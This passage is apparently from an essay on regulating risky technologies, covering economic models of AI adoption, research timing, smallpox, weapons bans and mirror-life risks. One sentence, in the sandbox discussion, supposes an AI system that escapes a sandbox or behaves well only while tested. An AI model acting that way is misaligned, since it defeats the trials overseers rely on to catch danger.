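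Now suppose the government allows a trial at 2 per cent of full scale in the first period, with gains and losses in proportion. Suppose also that the trial always exposes a danger in time to stop the full rollout. A safe technology then yields 1 in the trial and 50 afterwards, and a dangerous one causes a loss of 20. The expected value is 0.9 × 51 − 0.1 × 20 = 43.9. This is slightly worse than waiting if waiting would expose every danger, but better if waiting would expose fewer than about 99 per cent of them.

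The calculation changes if the harm doesn't shrink with the scale of the trial. A pathogen that can spread from one escape may cause the full loss of 1,000 even in a trial at 2 per cent of the planned scale. The trial is then worth 0.9 × 51 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −54.1, far worse than full deployment, because the government takes the whole risk and gives up most of the first period's benefit. A trial can also be too small to trigger the harm at all. If a danger appears only when millions of people use a technology, a successful trial with a thousand users provides little evidence about that danger.

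A government would therefore want to know where its evidence will come from. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology's effects often become evident only as people deploy it and build it into social and economic life. For such harms, *d* may be close to zero while the technology is still in the laboratory, so waiting alone would teach a government very little.

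Estimates of option value from real decisions are scarce. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica. But option value mattered considerably less than questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The same could easily be true of dangerous technologies, where doubts about the size and probability of the loss may matter far more than a precise estimate of the value of waiting.

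### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have recently applied this reasoning to AI, and their recommendations differ largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes. In their model, adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Gans (2024) describes this as a precautionary motive for delay.

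Surprisingly, they find that if the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A more capable technology offers bigger gains, but adopting it before anyone knows whether it is harmful also risks bigger losses.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies adopt new technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it causes. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally doesn't produce the best outcome. This limits broad policy-level measures, since a pace of adoption that suits one industry may be wrong for another.

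Gans generally favours faster adoption when harms come to light through use (learning by doing), because people discover the harms sooner and can respond to them. The argument is stronger if they can reverse the adoption. Gans and the Acemoglu-Lensman model could each be right about different harms. Faster use might reveal that an AI system gives bad medical advice, and a hospital could then stop using it, but it would be reckless to rely on use to find out whether a system could help someone start a pandemic.

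A third group has looked for ways to learn from using a technology without fully releasing it, and its recommendation has changed over time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing alone achieved the best outcome for society. Compulsory testing came close if tests were cheap and developers were liable for harm, even if the law capped the amount they had to pay.

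In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage procedure. A regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or try it in a "sandbox", a restricted setting for experiments. After a sandbox trial, the regulator either releases the algorithm or withdraws it. In this version of the model, the procedure achieves the best outcome.

They prefer it to the standard economic remedy for pollution, a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. The tax falls short because developers and the rest of society disagree about the risks, and the regulator can't observe what the developers expect. A developer who believes its algorithm is harmless will respond differently to the same tax than one who privately has doubts.

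The two-stage policy is similar to the small trial in the worked example and has the same weakness. It works only if the sandbox contains the harm and the trial reveals it. Both are plausible for an ordinary consumer product, but an AI system that could break out of the sandbox, or that behaved well only while being tested, would defeat the purpose of the trial.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

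*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date, and everyone may learn more as the scale increases and as time passes. The two sources can interact. For example, a side effect might become visible only after many people have used the technology for several years.

The company in the model can stop scaling up but can't scale back down. The model is therefore more restrictive than the two-stage proposal, in which a regulator can withdraw an algorithm after the trial. The company may also know more than the regulator, and it gives more relative weight to the technology's gains, or less to its harms, than society does.

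The regulator can choose from a wide range of taxes and restrictions. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date. A company pays nothing below the cap and isn't allowed to exceed it. The cap never falls, because nobody can undo past scaling, but how quickly it rises depends on what the regulator has learned.

The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, using only its own information. In the worked example, the cap might be 2 per cent of full scale in the first period. It would rise to 100 per cent if the trial produced no sign of danger, and otherwise stay at 2 per cent.

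Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy.

The regulator doesn't know how the company learns, so Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by how society fares with whichever kind of company makes that policy perform worst. By this standard, they prove in Theorem 1 that no policy they consider guarantees society a better outcome than the adaptive speed limit. This remains true if the regulator is also unsure how lopsided the company's preferences are.

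The proof has two steps. First, the company might know exactly what the regulator knows. No policy can do better than direct control in that case, so no policy can guarantee a better result than direct control gives. The harder step is to show that the speed limit always does at least this well. A company that scales up to the cap at every date produces the same result as direct control. A company that stays below the cap must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to see what happens before committing itself. Because the company is at least as keen on scaling up as society is, any reason that leads it to hold back is also a good enough reason for society.

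Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where replacing the rest of the plan would do at least as well for society with every possible company and better with some. Without this property, a company might speed up or stall to influence the next version of the rules, or the regulator might lose its reason to follow through once the technology is widespread. If the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust in the sense of Theorem 1, with the company's learning and preferences both unknown.

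Other policies fail. For example, if the cap is the same but charges decrease as the company approaches it, the company has a financial reason to scale up even when it has private doubts. The regulator would do better to flatten those charges and let the company stop early, so it would not want to keep this policy. The opposite design, which penalises a company overall for going up to the cap, fails the worst-case test.

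Companies also benefit from a rule that a regulator will keep. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's (2022) finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability created legal uncertainty. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues looked for a time-consistent mix of testing and approval, but conceded that it did not guarantee an efficient use of resources.

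The speed limit is robust to ignorance about the company, but the regulator still needs sensible beliefs about the technology. If the regulator puts the chance of a danger at 1 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, it will set the limit too high, and neither theorem will correct the error. The theorems also assume that the regulator's goals stay the same, so they don't rule out a new government with different priorities scrapping the limit.

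The model assumes a single company that is never more cautious than society. If a company holds back because it fears lawsuits that exaggerate the real harm, its slowness may be bad for everyone else, so the argument for letting it stop early no longer works. The model also leaves out rival states and companies beyond the regulator's reach. It assumes that harm starts at zero and grows with scale, which suits many products. But if even the smallest usable version of a technology could be catastrophic, the right cap might be zero until people learn enough about it without using it.

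Koh and Sanguanmoo say that their results also apply when the reason for going slowly is to gain time for safety research or new institutions. In that case, the danger itself can fade with time, though more slowly at larger scales. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. These are also the hard questions for AI companies' own if-then rules, which likewise tie permission to evidence.

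In June 2026, they judged in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. The learning from scaling is a fair example of learning by doing. The absence of significant harm is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the worked example deploying immediately turns out well nine times in ten and is still the wrong decision.

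### Which work belongs early

Research, recruitment and institution-building also have to happen in some order. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) first gives a reason to delay work, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

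Other kinds of work are more valuable early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course early. People benefit from skills and better organisation for longer if they acquire them sooner. Work that attracts more workers can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord suggests that an hour of early movement-building could very well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He adds that very fast growth might dilute a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Money, political influence and committed supporters are also fairly safe from nearsightedness. In Collingridge's terms, they are corrigible investments, because people can redirect them when they see the threat more clearly.

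Ord therefore recommended building general capacity first and doing mostly specific research later. He allowed for some early research, partly to find out whether a risk was credible and partly to win academic respect for the subject. He also mentioned serial depth, meaning that some projects have stages that can't overlap, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Such work has to begin early no matter how many people are available later, but Ord was unsure how many years ahead.

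Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that nobody knows when the threat will arrive. If it comes soon, only the people working now can help, whereas a later arrival would give many others time to work on it. An extra year of work usually achieves more when little has been done before it, so early scenarios may deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests. Preparations for a distant threat might also go unused, because another catastrophe or unforeseen event could come first.

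He tested this with a simple model of AI safety. "Soon" meant that roughly human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years. Because nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that each doubling of the total work helps about equally, the same assumption that favoured small fields in the comparison of broad and targeted budgets. The value of work on the soon problem, relative to work on the later one, is the product of three ratios:

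- how likely AI is to come soon compared with later
- how relevant today's work would be to the soon problem compared with the later one
- how much total work the later problem will receive compared with the soon one

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the less likely scenario is about three times as valuable as work on the more likely one.

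Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite extreme, in which all work attracts further work and both fields grow exponentially until someone needs a solution. In that case, the value of work depends on how likely each scenario is and how much work people have already done on it, but not on the deadline. The later scenario had already received about three times as much work, so work on the sooner one was about 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one.

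He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and treated the results as a weak reason to do more about early arrival. I agree that the reason is weak, because only five to eight people estimated each ratio and their estimates varied widely. In the first model, combining the lowest figures gives a product of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both argue from nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly. Ord treats it as a reason to postpone work on distant threats and Cotton-Barratt as a reason to work on near ones, and these positions are compatible. Cotton-Barratt also accepts that work aimed at AI that arrives late is useful mainly for attracting more people and attention.

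Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagree about how to spend an hour today when the date of the threat is uncertain. Ord relied mainly on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years in which recruitment could pay off. Cotton-Barratt gave separate weight to the possibility that the threat would arrive before recruitment had time to pay off.

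His figure of 3.3 implies that an hour of recruitment is worth more than an hour of direct work on the earlier problem if it produces more than roughly 3.3 hours of equally relevant work on the later one. Ord's hundredfold multiplier is far above that threshold, but it is a guess about a movement's early days, and he expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined.

The best choice also changes with time. Cotton-Barratt's 20-year window runs to 2035 and is more than half over. Ord expected career advice to shift from movement-building towards specialist technical work as the threat came closer. When the Effective Altruism Forum brought his essay back in January 2026, several readers still thought that more of the previous decade should have gone to building the community and less to research. But a reader in 2014 had pointed out that the two are hard to separate, because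 good research itself draws in new researchers, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk.

A governing body has reason to start early on training inspectors and securing the legal power to stop a project. Both are useful against many threats, and they take years to establish because a law usually has to pass before staff can be hired and inspections can begin. Detailed rules for one hazard can often wait until people understand it better, unless the hazard could arrive before inspectors are in place.

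## What happens when a hazard is eliminated or ruled out in advance?

A governing body with inspectors and legal powers can try to eliminate a hazard permanently, as the world did with smallpox, rather than only slow it down. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, but it was unusually well suited to eradication because the virus infected only humans, almost every patient developed a visible rash, and a cheap vaccine protected people for years. Health workers traced patients and vaccinated the people around them until no cases remained. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

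Laboratories still held samples of the smallpox virus after the disease stopped spreading naturally. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and died. Most laboratories later destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official stores, in the United States and the Soviet Union. The American and Russian governments still keep these stocks. The World Health Assembly has put off destroying them several times, partly so that scientists can test drugs and vaccines in case smallpox comes back.

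In July 2014, staff clearing a cold-storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. The virus in two of them could still grow. Even finding every such vial would not rule out smallpox's return. In 2018, David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta described rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered from a commercial supplier. They wanted it for a vaccine, and horsepox is not known to cause serious illness in people. But smallpox's genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s, so a skilled group might be able to rebuild that virus too.

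Destroying the official smallpox stocks would close one route to the disease's return, but someone could still build the virus from synthetic DNA. They would have to get past the DNA suppliers who screen their orders, and this screening is the kind of policy-level measure Bostrom recommends. Smallpox eradication, the most successful targeted removal of a hazard in history, therefore depends on a policy-level measure to last.

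### Two bans on weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs as weapons, but it provides for no routine inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

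Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme who emigrated that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He also reported that the programme, run by one of the two countries entrusted with the official smallpox stocks, had turned the virus into a weapon.

Inspections might have corrected the Soviet mistake about the Americans, but they are hard to design. The convention allows work with dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, so an inspector who finds a tank of anthrax has to work out what its owners want it for. States spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

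President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it in a country with nuclear weapons. The convention was easiest to implement in states that had already lost interest in biological weapons.

The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, yet Sandberg's review found that it seems to have held. When states agreed to it in 1995, a Chinese company was already advertising such a weapon, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon that autumn. Armies gave up very little, because the protocol covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. Soldiers can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they can still use other weapons against people.

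Bans are harder to agree on once armies value a weapon. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the laser ban, met to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026), 163 states had backed such negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against, and countries that already had the technology were reluctant to accept limits.

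### What a mirror organism would be

Governments tried to remove smallpox, anthrax bombs and blinding lasers only after each existed in some form. Mirror life has not been created, so governments can still rule it out before anyone has a sample to hide.

Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, a property chemists call chirality. All known life uses the same set, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA and RNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Someone would have to build it, because evolution works in small steps and could not flip all of ordinary life's molecules at once.

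*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that researchers have made mirror DNA, mirror proteins and some parts of a mirror cell's machinery, but nothing that can copy itself. The review suggests that AI could speed up the work, although there is little data on mirror molecules to train it on.

Mirror life once seemed like a safety measure. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a separate biology that would not interact with ordinary life. Industry could have used mirror microbes that no virus could infect. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who warned in *Science* that the same separateness could make mirror bacteria extremely dangerous. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarised a 299-page technical report.

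### Why predators and immune systems might fail

Many bacteria in the wild are killed, most often by bacteriophages, which are viruses that inject genes into a bacterium and use its machinery to make copies of themselves. Cooper and Sweere explain in *Microbial Primer* (2026) that a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read those genes. Single-celled grazers might swallow a mirror bacterium but would lack the enzymes to digest it. Many of the poisons that bacteria use against one another would probably fail too, because they work by fitting a particular molecule on the target.

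Mirror bacteria would also have trouble feeding, since most of the sugars and amino acids around them would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on them. Even if mirror bacteria divide slowly, their population may still grow if almost nothing kills them. As a hypothetical example, if ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, their population stays level. Mirror bacteria that divided once every three days would still multiply if a tenth of them died each day.

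The immune system also relies on molecules fitting together. Its first line of defence recognises molecules that are common on bacteria, signals an infection and sends cells to engulf the bacteria. It would mostly fail to recognise mirror versions of those molecules. Antibodies are more flexible, and the body could in principle make some that bind a mirror bacterium. But to produce them in quantity, it usually has to cut up the bacterium's proteins and display the pieces, and it also needs the signal from the first line of defence. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

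Some defences don't depend on handedness. White blood cells, for instance, can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres, and they attack what they swallow with reactive forms of oxygen. Cooper and Sweere don't know how far such defences could make up for the loss of the others. The intact parts of the immune system might cope if the parts work in parallel, but if each part depends on the one before it, a single failure could disable all the later ones.

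To estimate roughly how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, Cooper and Sweere look at people born with severe defects in either the immune system's alarm or its display of protein pieces. At least 40 per cent of them die even with aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more defences than either defect removes, so the comparison may understate the danger. But it may also exaggerate it, because some of the germs that infect these patients have specialised tools for invading human tissue, and Cooper and Sweere accept that these would probably not work in mirror form. They answer that bacteria regularly get through small wounds and the lining of the gut without such tools, and that mirror bacteria could then do harm simply by growing.

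Because plants and animals have similar weaknesses, Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

### From the warning to a strategy

Most of the 38 scientists had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist in the group, said at CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that they had looked for a fatal flaw in their reasoning and could not find one. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is, and the *Science* article gives no probability.

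Meetings followed in 2025 at Asilomar in California, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester. Participants at Asilomar signed an entreaty asking that nobody create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as quoted by Think Global Health. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror life, or said that the work they funded should avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

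Some of this agreement comes from the same circle of people. People who wrote the *Science* article set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organised several of the meetings and employs Sweere. The fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. An independent review by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety is better evidence. It supported the key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A report by UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee and a British government roundtable were also broadly consistent with the warning.

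By 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board had warned of possible catastrophe if self-copying mirror cells spread, according to the news site KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, which also reports that the World Health Organization considers such cells at least about a decade away. The advisers also want international rules before the technology becomes feasible, according to PSM7's *Учені створюють нову форму життя, яка може загрожувати людству*. In late September 2026, the National University of Singapore hosted another conference on the risks.

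American policy has been slower to address mirror organisms specifically. The May 2025 executive order on dangerous biological research covers work on infectious agents and toxins but does not name mirror organisms, so it might not apply to a mirror cell that nobody had shown to cause disease. In July 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published a fuller plan, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). It urges the United States to promise clearly not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. It also recommends working with China from the start, because a plan confined to American allies could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent.

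### The doubters

Some biologists think that mirror bacteria would die outdoors. Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirror life at the crossroads* that several speakers at two symposia in Japan took this view or one close to it. Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, pointed out that mirror bacteria could not pick up useful genes from ordinary ones and would therefore adapt slowly. If they could not make their own biotin or tryptophan, two complex compounds that cells need, they would probably go extinct before they evolved the ability.

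This is a good argument about a stripped-down cell, but it applies much less to a mirror copy of *E. coli*, since ordinary *E. coli* already makes both compounds. People disagree partly because they have different organisms in mind.

A physicist at one symposium guessed that a single escaped mirror organism would have almost no chance of surviving. Cooper and Sweere agree that many arrivals in a new environment might fail, but repeated escapes raise the chance that one will succeed. If each escape had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a lasting population, about 700 escapes would give a roughly 50% chance of at least one doing so, and people would be unlikely to eradicate the bacteria afterwards.

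The risk of infection is also in doubt. Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China, reports the argument that the sugar chains on a bacterium are less uniform in handedness than its proteins (Zhu, 2025). A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than the isolated mirror molecules that scientists have tested. If so, the experiments behind the warning overstate how well it could evade the immune system.

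Zhu is more worried about losing useful research. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke milder immune reactions, and companies and laboratories are developing dozens of them as possible drugs. Others might break down plastic or store data. Adamala and colleagues also value this work and recommend no new restrictions on it. Zhu fears that restrictions will spread anyway. As a precedent, researchers at the Japanese symposia cited rules on genetic modification, which they said had been hard to remove once governments introduced them.

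Zhu compares a moratorium to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. The comparison is weak because electrical accidents are local and engineers can learn from them. He makes a better point when he asks where such reasoning would stop, since physics and computer science also have distant, hypothetical dangers. Adamala and colleagues would presumably answer that few projects in those fields risk an irreversible disaster for so little benefit. Mirror bacteria might help manufacture mirror drugs, but chemists can make those drugs in other ways.

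Most participants at the larger of the two Japanese discussions, a meeting of cell-synthesis researchers, saw nothing wrong with creating mirror cells as long as scientists could control them. They had fragile artificial cells in mind and wanted strict containment. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that the result may reflect who attended. Many of these researchers would have to give something up under strict rules, as would Zhu, whose laboratory is trying to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell.

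### Would waiting for warning signs work?

Kalra and colleagues reject both usual ways of governing a new technology. They think reactive governance fails because it may be impossible to prevent the harm once a mirror organism exists. They also think adaptive governance, which adjusts the rules as evidence comes in, offers little protection because there are few reliable warning signs.

Countermeasures would probably do little once mirror bacteria had spread. A few existing antibiotics should still work on them, but antibiotics normally rely on the patient's immune system to clear the infection, and nobody could treat a forest or an ocean. Biologists might release mirror viruses to kill the bacteria, but the viruses would die off as the bacteria became scarce, leaving some bacteria alive. Hanks quotes the technical report as finding "little realistic prospect" of averting the damage this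 way.

A government might still have time to seize the first mirror cell, however. Cooper and Sweere expect it to be fragile and to survive only in carefully controlled laboratory conditions. But seizing the cell wouldn't erase the knowledge of how to make it. RAND expects the knowledge needed to copy and modify a mirror organism to spread quickly, and Adamala and colleagues think that removing built-in safeguards would be fairly simple compared with creating the cell. As with smallpox, destroying every known sample wouldn't stop someone from making another.

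Zhu suggests treating the first self-copying cell of ordinary handedness built from parts as a checkpoint. Nobody has yet assembled one, even from parts taken from living bacteria. A mirror cell would be much harder because chemists would have to make every part from scratch, so he argues that there would still be time after the checkpoint to pass rules against harmful mirror organisms.

No one knows how long the delay would be. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and it has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. At that pace the delay would be long. But it depends on how far mirror chemistry has advanced when someone reaches the checkpoint, and Zhu wants the chemistry to continue. A working mirror ribosome would speed up mirror protein production and could remove much of the delay he is counting on.

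At the cell-synthesis meeting, the common view was that the ordinary cell would arrive within a few years to a decade. One leading scientist there thought even a century might not be enough for mirror life. Laws and treaties also take years. If a treaty takes ten years to agree and mirror life follows the ordinary cell by eight, a government that starts negotiating at the checkpoint will be too late. The checkpoint makes more sense as a deadline for having rules in force. It would also give no warning if someone converted an ordinary bacterium step by step into a mirror one, though Zhu sees little evidence that this is possible.

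Better detectors would not solve this problem. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a test based on polarised light that could help to confirm an escape, but the organism would already exist by then.

Governments can still adapt rules to evidence that doesn't require a mirror organism. Scientists can expose immune cells to mirror molecules and try to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. The second test is informative because an ordinary bacterium among mirror sugars is in the same position as a mirror bacterium among ordinary ones. If the ordinary bacteria starved in every realistic mixture of nutrients, the case for a ban would weaken. Adamala and colleagues allow for such evidence. They oppose creating mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they want the rules reviewed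 regularly. RAND's claim therefore holds for the organism itself but goes too far if it means that governments can't learn anything useful before one is created.

### Which earlier steps to stop

People who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about how close researchers may come to building one. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit research aimed at creating one. They would also prohibit making a complete mirror genome, an equivalent set of genes, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They suggest monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. They would place no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules for medicine or on most work on ordinary synthetic cells.

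This leaves a large middle ground. A mirror ribosome is far from an organism, and Zhu expects it to drastically speed up drug discovery. But it would also be a big step towards making the full set of proteins, which Adamala and colleagues want to prevent. The same goes for a mirror version of the PURE system, a mixture of purified parts that makes proteins outside a cell. Some researchers at the Japanese symposia thought a self-copying mirror PURE system could provide many of the benefits of mirror life without a full organism. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed the original system, sees self-copying PURE as a route to mirror life and would prefer such research to proceed if containment can guarantee safety.

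Daisuke Kiga, a synthetic biologist at Waseda University, would set the limit on mirror-cell work at a later stage than Adamala and colleagues would. He would allow fragile mirror cells but control the mirror genes that could make them hardier. He thinks this is practical because DNA suppliers already have a monitoring scheme for ordinary genes. But Kiga accepts that someone might upgrade a fragile cell, and each such cell would bring a determined builder closer to a dangerous one. Adamala and colleagues want several difficult and expensive steps to always remain before anyone could build a dangerous cell.

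Researchers at the cell-synthesis meeting tended to resist red lines when they imagined their own work crossing them. John Evans and several co-authors, including two of the 38 scientists, have proposed points at which researchers would stop and deliberate before going further. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, calls this an excellent procedure for legitimate researchers but objects that it takes too little account of people who want to cause a catastrophe. Someone planning an attack will not stop to deliberate and will benefit from any precursor that careful researchers decide to publish.

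Stopping research only at the genome and the full protein set is probably too late if a mirror ribosome makes those proteins easy to produce. Banning the ribosome would prevent medical research in order to avoid something that may be decades away. A reasonable compromise might be to let a few supervised laboratories work on it and restrict who can obtain it. Industry might do something similar anyway. A chief scientist at a biotechnology company told the Japanese meeting that a firm with a mirror protein-making kit would probably sell it as long as there was demand, but only to authorised customers.

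### What makes a removal last

| Hazard | Can outsiders check? | What must people give up? | Who could bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Patients are easy to spot, vials are not | Almost nothing | Holders of stocks, or a skilled laboratory |
| Biological weapons | The convention has no routine inspections | A weapon that some states want | Many states with a biotechnology industry |
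| Blinding lasers | The protocol has no inspections | A weapon with limited use | Any advanced arms maker |
| Mirror life | Suppliers could screen orders, but secret work is hard to find | Little for the organism, more for its precursors | Nobody yet |

Verification alone doesn't explain these results. Neither weapons ban had inspectors, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the one on a weapon its leaders badly wanted. The laser ban seems to have survived because few armies wanted the weapon, which fits the pattern in Sandberg's review. Participants in the Japanese discussion gave human cloning as a rare example of an international ban that has held, and noted that cloning had limited benefits.

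People lose less by complying with a ban when substitutes exist, as they did when industry replaced CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Chemists can already make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria, so a ban on mirror life would give up relatively little. The benefits of a mirror ribosome are harder to replace, so commercial pressure is likely to build first around precursors like this one. Mikami, a social scientist at Keio University, warned Japanese researchers that countries tend to keep their rules soft for economic reasons, as they did with genome editing.

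Ruling out a hazard in advance is also easier when few groups are able to create it. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars to create mirror microbes. Few groups could raise that much without a government or a large foundation noticing. The price will probably fall as the chemistry improves, which is a reason to agree on rules while a handful of funders can still enforce them.

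Nobody knows how to make mirror life, which gives a ban on it a large advantage over efforts to eliminate smallpox. Destroying the last vials of smallpox can't erase its published genome, but stopping the first mirror bacterium from being made would prevent anyone from learning a proven method. That protection is temporary if each precursor reveals more of the method, so the ban's effectiveness depends heavily on how the dispute over ribosomes and artificial cells is resolved.

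A ban on mirror life might be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention. An inspector can't tell from a tank of anthrax whether its owners are making a vaccine or a weapon. A complete mirror genome would be much less ambiguous if states had already agreed that nobody has a legitimate reason to make one. Kalra and colleagues want transparency and verification, and consider secrecy unworkable and destabilising. Alibek's story supports them, because his colleagues wrongly assumed that their rivals were cheating.

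## Does removing hazards one by one bring the total risk down?

A successful ban on mirror life would deal with one hazard. How much a series of such successes would reduce the total risk depends on how many other hazards are still hidden, how quickly people find them and how quickly new ones appear. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how these factors combine.

Suppose there are ten unidentified hazards. A search finds and removes each one at a rate *s*, and each one triggers a catastrophe at a rate *h*. A rate of 0.01 a year means a chance of about 1 per cent each year. Every hazard is eventually removed or triggers a catastrophe, and the chance that it triggers one before the search finds it is *h*/(*s* + *h*).

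With *s* = 0.09 and *h* = 0.01, each hazard has a 10 per cent chance of triggering before the search removes it. The chance that none of the ten ever triggers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Catastrophe is still probable because the search has to remove all ten hazards in time.

A government could spend more on searching. Raising *s* to 0.19 cuts each hazard's chance of triggering before it is found to 5 per cent, and raises the chance that none does to about 60 per cent. Or the government could pass a general rule, such as stricter laboratory safety, that halves *h* for all ten hazards. The chance that none triggers before it is found would then be about 58 per cent.

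The two policies look equally good only because the example assumes that searching can find every hazard. Suppose existing methods can't detect two of the ten hazards. The chance that neither is triggered within 50 years is about 37 per cent. Faster searching doesn't improve that chance, but halving *h* raises it to about 61 per cent.

### Adding new hazards

Now let new hazards appear at a rate of λ a year. If *N* is the number still hidden, then on average

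change in *N* per year = λ − (*s* + *h*)*N*

The stock stops changing when arrivals equal departures, which happens at

*N* = λ/(*s* + *h*)

Each hidden hazard triggers at rate *h*, so the rate of catastrophes is then λ*h*/(*s* + *h*).

If one new hazard appears every ten years (λ = 0.1) and the other numbers keep their starting values, the stock settles at one hidden hazard and the danger at 1 per cent a year. Cutting the danger to 0.1 per cent a year requires searching eleven times as fast, and cutting it to 0.01 per cent requires finding a typical new hazard within about five weeks of its appearance. Faster searching can't bring the danger to zero while new hazards keep appearing, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe keeps shrinking with time. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 37 per cent over a thousand years.

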